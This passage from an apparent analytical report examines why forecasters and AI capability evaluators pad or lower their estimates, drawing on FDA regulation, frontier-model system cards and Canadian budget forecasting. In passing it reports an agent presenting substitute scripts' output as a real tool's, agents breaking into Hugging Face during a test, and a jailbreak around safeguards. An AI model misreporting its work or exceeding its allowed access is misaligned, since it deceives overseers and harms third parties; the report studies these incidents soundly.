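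The second method had the lower average loss in all six comparisons that used this weight. For pneumonia, its loss was 0.749, against 0.805 for the version trained with the weights. The gain was 1.4% for another lung finding, infiltration, and 27% for recognising cats in a standard set of images. The final classifications improved less, and in two of the six comparisons they did not improve.

Autor and colleagues attribute the result to the incentive to learn. If the best answer is close to 100% for most beliefs, learning more hardly changes it. By analogy, an evaluator with w = 99 whose belief rises from 50% to 80% after a month of tests would move her report only from 99% to 99.7%. The effect reverses at very low probabilities, where a rise in belief from 1% to 2% moves the report from 50% to 67%. The analogy is limited because the experiments concern software that learns by following the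 slope of its loss function, and human evaluators have other reasons to be curious.

### Rational for the author, misleading for the reader

Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, argued that biased forecasts can be rational, though economists once tended to treat them as evidence of irrationality. He showed that under LINEX loss, a standard unbiased forecast always has a higher expected loss than one with the right bias, so a rational forecaster who wants to minimize that loss would report the biased number.

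Forecasts can be biased even when the penalties for overestimating and underestimating are equal. Under squared error, for example, a forecast with a small bias can beat an unbiased one if it varies less. Zellner discussed a survey in which almost all forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated economic growth. He concluded that past errors alone could not show whether the cause was the unusual period, irrationality or deliberate adjustment. Economists later developed ways to estimate a forecaster's penalties from her errors, but these methods need further assumptions.

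A report is "rational" in this theory if it minimises the author's expected penalty, even if it is inaccurate or of no use to anyone else. Suppose a shopkeeper expects to sell 50 loaves but orders 60, because running out costs her more than throwing bread away. Her order is a decision whose costs she bears, and it misleads no one. But if she tells a new owner that she expects to sell 60, she is giving a false estimate of demand.

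An evaluator's report is usually closer to the statement than to the order, because its readers want to learn about the model and face penalties of their own. She can report her 90th percentile without misleading them if she labels it as such. If she presents it as her best estimate, she lowers her own expected penalty but gives them a less accurate description of the evidence.

### Private and social penalties

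The penalties in these formulas are the ones the forecaster faces, such as blame, lawsuits, a lost job or a damaged reputation. Society's penalties are the injuries from a missed danger and the benefits lost to a false alarm. The forecaster's ratio of penalties can differ widely from society's, especially when one kind of error is easier to see.

Drug regulation is a well-studied example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a drug that kills people or by keeping out one that would have saved lives. The second mistake is much harder to notice, because a deadly drug produces identifiable victims, while nobody finds out what an unused drug would have done.

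Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to deaths caused by drugs it approves, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. They count a life saved by a drug as 1 and a life taken by it as w. If a drug has a 15% chance of saving a patient and a 10% chance of killing him, it raises his chance of survival by 5 percentage points. A regulator with w = 1 would approve it, and one with w above 1.5 would reject it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour w = 1 because it maximises the patient's chance of survival.

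The instructors of a training course for FDA officials once asked them why they did not want to base decisions on their own best estimates of uncertain risks. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. Thalidomide was a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had not approved it at the time, but officials still feared such an error decades later.

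Uncertainty can increase the private penalty for an error. In a survey by Viscusi, 91 US state judges imagined running a drug company and chose between two drugs used in medical scans. The old drug was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, with guesses from zero to 1 in 50,000. For three million patients, the expected deaths were 30 with the old drug and 20 with the new one. Even so, 57% of the judges chose the old drug, mainly because they expected less legal liability from a familiar risk. In the theory of asymmetric loss, weaker evidence increases padding even when the penalties stay fixed. If people also face harsher blame for errors about unfamiliar risks, they have a second reason to pad.

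A regulator can build caution into the estimates as well as the weights. Suppose the best estimates are that a drug kills 2% of patients and saves 5%, each with a standard error of 1 point. A regulator who moves both figures two standard errors in the cautious direction will use 4% killed and 3% saved, and reject a drug that on balance saves lives. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that such adjustments do little harm when the estimates are precise and more as they become uncertain.

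Their evidence is stronger on the FDA's incentives than on its numbers. They concede that padding of this kind at the FDA is "not well documented", and that outsiders cannot easily see how the agency balances risks and benefits. The agency also cut its median approval time for standard drugs from 22 months to about 12 between 1993 and 2003.

A regulator who gives extra weight to deaths caused by a drug may be representing the public rather than protecting himself, since many patients also think it worse to die from a drug than to die for lack of one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser recognise that ignoring such attitudes would mean overruling the people the agency serves. But even if the whole public endorsed the extra weight, it would be a reason to demand safer drugs and would not make any drug more likely to kill.

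Private penalties can also push an estimate down. An AI evaluator's employer might lose sales whenever she raises an alarm, while outsiders rarely discover a miss. A miss may be 20 times as bad as a false alarm for society, but for her it could be half as bad as a false alarm. With w = 0.5, she would report about 5% when she believes the probability is 10%.

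## Which way AI evaluators are pushed

People who worry about padding assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. That is very likely true for society, but evaluators and their employers face their own penalties.

### The price of each error

Missing a dangerous capability can lead to a lawsuit. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission had already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

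Governments can also restrict sales. The US imposed export controls that affected Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models had returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

These cases concern weak safeguards and poor containment more than low estimates of ability. They give a company a strong reason to protect its models, but only an indirect reason to want higher estimates from its evaluators. A high estimate could even hurt the company. If its staff had written that a serious attack was 30% likely, a plaintiff could cite the figure to show that the company foresaw the harm.

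False alarms cost money more predictably. They can delay a release, as when OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and they can lead to safeguards that annoy paying customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave the model classifiers that passed many biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic said in the system card that it had prioritised robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. By August it had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Those false alarms were about users' requests rather than the model, but a verdict that a model is dangerous leads a company to install such classifiers.

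Which way evaluators are pushed depends heavily on how often misses come to light. Suppose a miss costs a company 20 times as much as a false alarm, but only if it comes to light, while the company pays for every false alarm. If one miss in five comes to light, the effective penalty ratio is 4, and an evaluator who believes the probability of danger is 10% does best to report 31%. If only one miss in fifty comes to light, the ratio is 0.4 and her best report is about 4%. Nobody has measured this rate for AI, though the incidents and lawsuits of 2026 have probably raised it.

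### Three kinds of evaluator

Evaluators inside a company share its interest in making sales and avoiding lawsuits. They also have professional reputations to protect, and many of them chose the job because they worry about the risks they evaluate. Their findings then go to other people. At Anthropic, for example, specialists write up the evidence and ask colleagues for feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination. Any of these people could make the verdict more or less cautious.

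Outside evaluators lose no sales when a company withholds a model, and a missed danger would embarrass them, so they may tend to overestimate risk. But they usually need the company's permission to test a model before release, and the company might not invite back a group that raised too many false alarms.

The little evidence on outside evaluators is mixed. SecureBio's method of handling refusals gave Astra a lower laboratory score than OpenAI's method. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports SecureBio's earlier findings on ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. The agent answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But it also failed to install a protein-design tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

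Government institutes resemble the drug regulators who feared another thalidomide, because the public would blame them for a disaster they failed to foresee. However, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not decide whether a company may release a model, so a false alarm would hurt it less than it would hurt a drug regulator. It also answers to ministers, who may want AI investment as well as safety. These are guesses based on the institute's position, and they don't show that it has skewed any result.

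### Precautionary classifications

The best-known signs of upward pressure are cases where a company applied strong safeguards without finding that a model had crossed the threshold for them. The first was Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic called its use of the ASL-3 protections a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

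Anthropic wrote that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. It also launched the protections early so that it could develop, test and refine them before it needed them. That would be a good reason even if Opus 4 itself were unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

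In this case the action was cautious, and there is no sign of a padded estimate. Anthropic gave no probability and said it had not reached a finding. But the wording was easy to misread, and the reader who quoted the passage was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025. It decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed:

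- On errors in laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%.
- On troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- Seven biosecurity experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

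OpenAI based its decision partly on accumulated progress. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single step looking important. This argument belongs in the estimate because it concerns how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold. If each of four upgrades has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, given that no earlier upgrade has, the chance that the model has crossed it after all four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

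OpenAI did not publish a probability, so readers cannot separate this reasoning from the extra caution. A lack of "definitive evidence" is compatible with a probability of 10% or 80%. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) more clearly separated the likelihood of harm from the decision about safeguards. He said the company could not be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Both statements can be true if the possible harm is severe enough.

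Fortune also wrote that OpenAI had classed the model as "high risk", which is different from treating it as highly capable, since the safeguards were there to reduce the risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying the model as "High" without definitive evidence. Such praise is a small reward for precautionary labels, whatever the evaluators believe.

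OpenAI used almost the same sentences for its next major model, GPT-5. In 2026 it extended the approach to hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose one with "mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity". The phrase describes OpenAI's response to the model without specifying how capable the company thought it was.

### Two verdicts on Mythos 5

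In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic made one classification cautiously and another reluctantly. The two names refer to one underlying model, which Anthropic assessed for its ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with new ones (CB-2).

For CB-1, Anthropic wrote that it would classify the model as having the capability "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This burden of proof is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but the resulting label is a poor guide to how likely the model is to have the capability. If evidence counted as compelling only when it put that probability below 5%, a model with a 6% chance of having the capability would get the same label as one with a 95% chance.

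In June the company wrote that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. In its September summary for the next version, Mythos 5.1, it wrote that "we judge that the model has" them, though other passages were less firm. The average score on the two long virology tasks was 0.84 both times. The firmer wording may reflect other evidence, such as expert ratings, or just a difference in drafting. Of the published verdicts discussed here, this one comes closest to restating a precaution as a claim about the model.

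Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The strongest evidence that it did came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

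Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement as evidence against this. In a separate trial, five teams developed catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical gaps.

Anthropic also said that it gives less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-specified tasks. It knew this pattern best from software engineering and believed that it holds in biology too. This adjustment corrects a bias if it matches the true gap between tests and real work. But Anthropic did not state the adjustment's size, and too large a correction would make the estimate too low, the opposite of a precautionary margin's effect.

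The definition of CB-2 may push evaluators in the same direction. A model meets it only if it can replace rare expertise across the whole process, from designing a weapon to deploying it. Evaluators can justify "not crossed" by finding one serious weakness, but they can't safely demonstrate the whole process to show that the threshold has been crossed. An honest evaluator who waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to announce the crossing late.

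Anthropic took more precautions than the verdict required. It thought the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards, so it gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. If the estimate itself leaned either way, it leaned towards less danger.

Anthropic took the same approach to hacking with Fable 5.1, choosing "a wider safety margin" because the model had become more capable. It acknowledged that the classifiers would therefore continue to block some harmless requests. Anthropic declared this precautionary margin and applied it to the safeguards, so it can't become part of an evaluator's estimate of the model's ability.

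Anthropic made another change in that system card that is harder to classify. It raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. This doesn't prove padding. An evaluator who pads will report a higher number when she is less certain, but an evaluator who doesn't pad may do so too. Suppose danger begins 20 points above the second evaluator's best guess on some scale, and her beliefs follow a normal distribution. If her standard deviation doubles from 10 points to 20, her probability of danger rises from about 2% to 16% without any padding.

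### Why test scores tend to be low

Tests can underestimate what an AI model can do. Developers often call their results a lower bound on ability, because the best score testers get on a task cannot be higher than the best score anyone could get.

A model's score is a lower bound on what it can do only if the test is uncontaminated, and even then it is not automatically a lower bound on the danger the model poses. If a model finds the answers online, its score may exaggerate its reasoning ability. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 43% on the protocol test when it could browse the web, but the score fell after the company did more to remove contaminated results. A high score on a contained task can also overstate how much the model would help an attacker in a laboratory.

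How large is the shortfall? The most detailed criticism from 2025 came from Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and gave several examples of weak elicitation, including one from Meta:

| Test | Company's first score | Later or outside score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, a set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
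| DeepMind, AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one |
| Anthropic, AI research tasks (Claude Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR had tested the model with its own set-up |

Stein-Perlman called these examples "cherry-picked", so they do not show the average gap. Anthropic also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, gaps of this size could easily reverse an evaluation's verdict.

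The DeepMind figures differ partly because they measure different things. A model that solves a task 15% of the time will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time. The second number is more relevant to a hacker who can retry easily and see at once whether an attack worked than to someone growing a virus, who may need weeks to discover a mistake.

Weak elicitation lowers scores even when no one has an incentive to lower them. Testers run out of time, tools break, and models stop before finishing tasks. Incentives affect how hard a company looks for the resulting shortfall and whether the company corrects for it. If a low score allows a release, the company has less reason to spend another month trying to raise it.

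Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies published results that often looked strong, then concluded that their models were safe without explaining the connection. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3, which did well on the first and matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model just short of the "High" threshold, without explaining why or what result would have changed its mind. DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did better than an earlier model on all three of its simulated networks, but did not give the scores. The earlier model had already passed two of the three.

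An unsupported conclusion may still be correct. Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, though Meta's tests had not shown this. One reader replied that demanding standards for calling a model dangerous are reasonable, because the tests leave out long-term memory and continued learning, which matter in real work. On that view, strong scores are not very worrying, and weak elicitation matters less.

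Anthropic has since disclosed more of its reasoning. In its Mythos 5 card, it listed the best evidence for and against CB-2 and explained how it weighed it, but readers still could not tell what result would have changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz (November 2026) made the same complaint about a later model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

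### The commercial interest in release

Companies earn money from models they release, so they have a reason to prefer low estimates. This motive is weaker once a company has working safeguards for a threshold, because it can declare the threshold crossed and still release the model. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's strong safeguards.

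A high estimate hurts a company far more when the required safeguards don't exist yet. If commercial interest affects verdicts, we would expect companies to declare a threshold crossed when they have the safeguards for it and to hesitate over the next one up. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It had prepared its ASL-3 protections before it applied them to Opus 4, and it now readily treats its models as CB-1. It has not found that any model crosses CB-2 or its threshold for automated AI research.

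Honest evaluators would produce much the same record, however, because models reach lower thresholds before higher ones. There is also at least one counterexample, in which OpenAI, despite the delays to the model, declared that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold.

The verdict on AI research looks the most open to dispute. For Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. Several of its automated tests could no longer rule the capability out, because recent models had beaten the best human scores. Anthropic therefore relied more on staff experience and on internal measurements that it did not publish. This was reasonable, since passing an easy test does not show that a model has the capability, but it replaced evidence that outsiders could check with evidence that they could not.

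By November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited this estimate in arguing that Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2. Because the best guess was so close to a doubling, a small bias in either direction could change the verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons, so anyone comparing verdicts from different months needs to check whether they used the same threshold.

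Good safeguards can weaken the incentive to estimate carefully. Anthropic wrote that it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when its protections already keep the risk low. That saves effort but leaves readers, such as researchers who track progress between models, with a vaguer estimate.

### Publicity and the Mythos Preview

A company may also overstate a danger to make its product sound impressive. Like the fear of missing a real danger, this motive raises the estimate, but it has nothing to do with precaution.

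Critics suspected Anthropic of this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, limited the model to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, called the model's ability to build attacks "a step-change" and gave it as a main reason for the limited release. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that its release had not led to disaster.

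In June, the research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated finding flaws in software from exploiting known flaws, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared both models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics' comparison had some basis, because several early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Other tests were too easy to separate the two models.

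AISI, a government evaluator, also found a real advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", while noting that performance in the field was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI reported that the released version completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

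The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

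Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities were not just hype, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. The check is not fully independent of Anthropic, because the index includes a benchmark the company created and some results it reported. It still shows that outsiders can test a capability claim within a few months if it concerns something they can measure. They could not have graded the word "leap" in Anthropic's announcement without first deciding how large a leap should be.

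### The net direction

Publicity and fear of missing a dangerous capability push estimates up, and commercial interest pushes them down. Weak elicitation also lowers the scores that evaluators base their estimates on. It is unclear from the published record whether the upward or downward pressures are stronger overall, and the balance may differ between stages. An evaluator could start with a score that is too low, make a generous correction for weak elicitation and end up close to the truth. She could also make a fair correction, only for her colleagues to discount the result because it came from a test.

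Precautionary classifications are weak evidence that evaluators pad their estimates. They show that companies sometimes act before they have a firm finding, but a company whose threshold for acting is a 5% probability should do that even when its estimate is a calibrated 10%. To detect padding, we would need to know the probability the evaluators believed, or at least the one they reported, and companies rarely publish either.

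The evidence that scores are too low is more direct, because researchers have repeated some tests and obtained much higher results. But this evidence comes from a few selected cases, mostly involving models from 2025 or earlier, and it concerns scores rather than final verdicts.

Outcomes would help reveal bias in evaluations, but they are scarce for the gravest risks. If nobody uses a model to build a biological weapon, the model may have been incapable of helping, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A bias in either direction could therefore persist for years. To measure such a bias, researchers need forecasters who regularly publish a number and later learn the true value, as government budget offices do.

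## Cautious budgets in Canada and Britain

Every year Canada's Finance Department forecasts the federal government's revenue, spending and budget balance, and the public accounts later show how far off the forecasts were. In the decade before 2005, the balance kept coming out better than forecast. Britain's Treasury also made cautious forecasts from 1997, but it announced how much it had adjusted them and invited auditors to check the adjustment.

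### Canada's rule against deficits

Canada's earlier economic forecasts had been too optimistic so often that, by the early 1990s, investors had begun to discount the federal government's plans. The government had by then run deficits for more than twenty years. In 1994 the finance minister, Paul Martin, promised to meet his deficit-reduction targets "come hell or high water". The government reached a surplus in 1997–98, its first since 1969–70, and from then on an unwritten rule forbade a deficit in any year.

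To protect itself, the Canadian government put a cushion in each budget. The Finance Department averaged the economic forecasts of about twenty private forecasters, used the average to forecast revenue and spending, and subtracted the cushion from the forecast balance. The cushion usually consisted of a contingency reserve of 3 billion Canadian dollars and another $1 billion for "economic prudence" (Joyce, 2009, *Prudent Budgeting and Budgetary Process Effectiveness in Canada's Federal Government*). The 2003 budget, for instance, forecast revenue of $184.7 billion and spending of $180.7 billion for the coming year. The department set aside the $4 billion difference as the cushion, so the published balance was zero.

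The Department of Finance Canada declared its $4 billion cushion as a precautionary margin, so anyone could add it back to get the department's estimate. If that estimate had been calibrated, results would have beaten the published balance by about the size of the cushion on average. They beat it by an average of $5.6 billion a year from 1997–98, according to the department's *Concerns Over Transparency in Federal Fiscal Planning* (2006).

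Even $5.6 billion understates the errors, because governments spent much of the unexpected money, or used it to cut taxes, before the year was over. Joyce calculated that with exact forecasts, the budgets could have allocated an average of $12 billion a year more than they assumed, with a range from $4 billion to $24 billion. The $12 billion probably includes the declared cushion, which was about a third as large.

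### O'Neill's diagnosis

In 2005 the economist Tim O'Neill reviewed the forecasts for the Finance Department. He then presented his findings to MPs, and his testimony appears in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2005). He had counted how often each part of the budget missed in the cautious direction over ten years. A sign test shows how surprising the counts would be if every year were a fair coin toss between a forecast that is too high and one that is too low:

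| Forecast | Cautious error | Years out of ten | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Too low | 7 | 0.34 |
| Spending | Too high | 9 | 0.02 |
| Cost of servicing the debt | Too high | 8 | 0.11 |
| Budget balance | Too low | 10 | 0.002 |

For spending, the chance that at least nine of ten tosses land the same way is 22/1,024, or about 2%. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 11 have at least nine heads and another 11 have at least nine tails.

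These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the years are not independent. An economic boom can last for several years and make every forecast in that period too pessimistic. If ten years of budgets were only as informative as five independent years, the chance of the balance always missing in the same direction would be 2/32, or about 6%. The balance also depends on revenue and spending, so its perfect record is not separate evidence. And if O'Neill compared results with the published balance, the declared cushion alone would have produced many of the "better than forecast" years, though this would not affect the count for spending.

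O'Neill first considered innocent explanations for the budget errors. Errors in the economic forecasts and later data revisions together explained a large part of them in only about four of the ten years. They could hardly explain the errors in the spending forecasts, which depend little on the economy. The remaining errors were in the same direction and mostly small. He concluded that officials had responded to the no-deficit rule by adding "implicit prudence", an undeclared cushion on top of the declared one. In this report's terms, they had padded their estimates.

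He told MPs that there was "no direct evidence" for this and that he had inferred it from the pattern. He did not blame the officials. He thought it was appropriate for them to make sure the government's policy succeeded, and that a rule that allowed no exceptions inevitably made them cautious.

Joyce, a former senior budget official, found more support for the diagnosis by examining the budget piece by piece. The department had, for example, been raising its interest rate forecast as a precaution, which inflated the expected cost of the debt. This padding became public when the government announced in the 2000 budget that it would stop.

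The large transfers to provinces and individuals serve as a rough comparison group. Legislated formulas determine them and several departments help forecast them, so officials had little room to add a private cushion. Forecast errors for these transfers were split about equally between overestimates and underestimates. By contrast, spending that departments controlled directly came in below forecast in all but two years. Some of that may reflect real underspending, since a department faced serious consequences for exceeding its limit.

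The declared cushion was also too small to rule out a deficit. The budget balance is a small difference between two large numbers, revenue and spending, so a 1% surprise in revenue moved it by about $2 billion. O'Neill estimated that ruling out a deficit in any single year would take $7 billion to $9 billion, about twice the usual cushion. If $8 billion would have prevented a deficit in 95 years out of 100, and errors follow a normal distribution, $4 billion would have prevented one in only about 79. Officials ordered never to run a deficit would have had good reason to look for the rest of the margin elsewhere.

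Joyce suggests that ministers would have objected to a larger declared cushion, because they could not promise that money to voters. A hidden cushion avoided this objection. Many people had also added to it, including some unknown to the officials who assembled the budget, so declaring a larger cushion might not have made the hidden one any smaller.

### The comparison with other countries

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared Canada with ten other rich countries to help with the Finance Department's review. In *How Do Canadian Budget Forecasts Compare with Those of Other Industrial Countries?*, Mühleisen, Danninger and colleagues (2005) found that Canada had underestimated its budget balance more than any of the others since 1995. Canada's balance was better than forecast by an average of 1.1% of GDP, compared with 0.8% in Italy and 0.5% in Britain. In France and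 Germany it was slightly worse than forecast.

About 0.3 points of Canada's 1.1% came from the declared cushion, and the other 0.8 points came from errors in revenue and spending. Like O'Neill, Mühleisen and colleagues saw that few of these errors were large, but nearly all were in the same direction, so they added up.

Their results also suggest that much of the error could have been unintentional. Canada's economy grew about half a percentage point a year faster than the budgets assumed, and faster growth brings in more tax. Once the researchers allowed for errors in forecasting GDP, their tests no longer detected a bias in the revenue forecasts. Excluding the declared cushion, the government predicted the balance about as badly as private forecasters, who had no deficit rule to obey. The combined balance of Canada's provinces also beat its forecasts, by $4.7 billion a year.

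The tests for Canada used at most nine years of data, so they could easily have missed a real bias. Private forecasters could not see the department's detailed data and may have relied on its published figures, in which case their forecasts would have copied its caution. The hidden cushion was probably real but smaller than the surprise surpluses suggest, since strong growth explains much of the error in revenue, though little of the error in spending.

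Mühleisen and colleagues called conservative budgeting rational when missing a target does more harm than beating it, and they cited Zellner's work on biased forecasts. They also found that countries with more volatile economies tended to forecast growth and revenue more cautiously. This fits the theory of asymmetric loss, under which padding should grow with uncertainty. Canada, for example, had the third most volatile output of the eleven countries. But with so few countries and so many possible explanations to test, the match could be a coincidence.

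### Change the rule or change the forecaster?

O'Neill proposed changing the rule so that the government would aim for a surplus on average over the economic cycle, which would permit a deficit in a severe recession. Such a target needs a smaller cushion because good and bad years partly cancel out. If each year's error has a standard deviation of $5 billion and the years are independent, the average error over four years has a standard deviation of $2.5 billion, so half the cushion gives the same protection. The reduction is smaller when errors persist from year to year, as Canada's did.

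O'Neill said that if the government insisted on keeping its rule, everyone would have to accept a much larger cushion. He also wanted budgets to set out explicit scenarios and discuss the risks more fully.

He opposed creating a separate office like the US Congressional Budget Office to make short-term forecasts, and advised the finance committee to stop hiring its own four forecasters. Their predictions had differed by $4 billion for a financial year that was almost over, and by about $7.5 billion for the next two. He did not see how a fifth forecast would improve accuracy. He also thought a rival forecast might let the government escape responsibility for its own forecast.

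Several members of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance disagreed. Monte Solberg, a Conservative, said the no-deficit rule had become a "lowball-the-surplus rule". But he doubted changing it would be enough, because the same officials would still answer to a minister with a political interest in the numbers. Yvan Loubier of the Bloc Québécois objected that Parliament was entitled to its own advice, and suggested averaging the middle two of the four forecasts.

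Ellen Russell, one of the four hired forecasters, replied to O'Neill in an October 2005 briefing for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. She argued that if the rule was what distorted the department's forecasts, people not bound by it should do better with the same data. She wanted an independent body with full access to the department's information, because outsiders lacked that access and insiders could not be trusted to interpret the information neutrally. She also wanted forecasters to give elected politicians the most accurate information they could and leave the political judgements to them.

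Russell agreed that the no-deficit rule should go, but she saw a problem with another of O'Neill's proposals, a lower target for government debt. If ministers had to pay off debt quickly, they would again benefit from "surprise" surpluses, and officials would have the same reason to pad.

O'Neill was right that a new office would not remove the uncertainty. But the spread among the four forecasters is a poor argument against independent forecasts, because spread is a different problem from bias. If one forecaster misses by $4 billion in a random direction and another is always $4 billion too low, their errors are the same size, but the first forecaster's errors average out, and comparing the two would expose the second's bias within a few years. Outside forecasters had also underestimated the surpluses, however, so the independence Russell proposed might have changed little without better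 data.

### The return to deficits

Canada tried parts of both remedies, though not in a way that tested either. The Conservatives won office in 2006, and in their first budget they acknowledged that the government had adopted "a high degree of prudence". They also listed criticisms, including that the real cushion had been larger than the announced one. Later that year, Parliament created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer to give its members independent analysis of the public finances. The first officer, Kevin Page, started work in 2008.

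The new government also stopped calling its cushion "prudence". It called the $3 billion reserve "planned debt reduction" instead, and had cut it to $2.3 billion by 2008. Joyce found no sign that the hidden cushion shrank at the same time.

The cushion was far too small to absorb the recession of late 2008, and the government planned for several years of deficits in its 2009 budget. The no-deficit rule therefore lapsed before anyone could find out whether an independent budget officer would have removed the padding that the rule encouraged.

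### Britain's quarter point

The British Treasury put its caution into a single, published assumption. Ruth Kelly, a Treasury minister, explained to Parliament that when the Treasury forecast the public finances, it deliberately assumed that the economy's trend growth rate was a quarter of a percentage point below its "neutral view" (Hansard, 2003). The assumed rate was 2.5% a year, so the neutral view was 2.75%.

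After five years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year is about 1.2% smaller than one growing at 2.75%. If the government collects roughly 40% of GDP in revenue, assuming the lower rate reduces expected revenue in the fifth year by about 0.5% of GDP. The Treasury published both its neutral view and the size of the adjustment, so readers could undo the adjustment.

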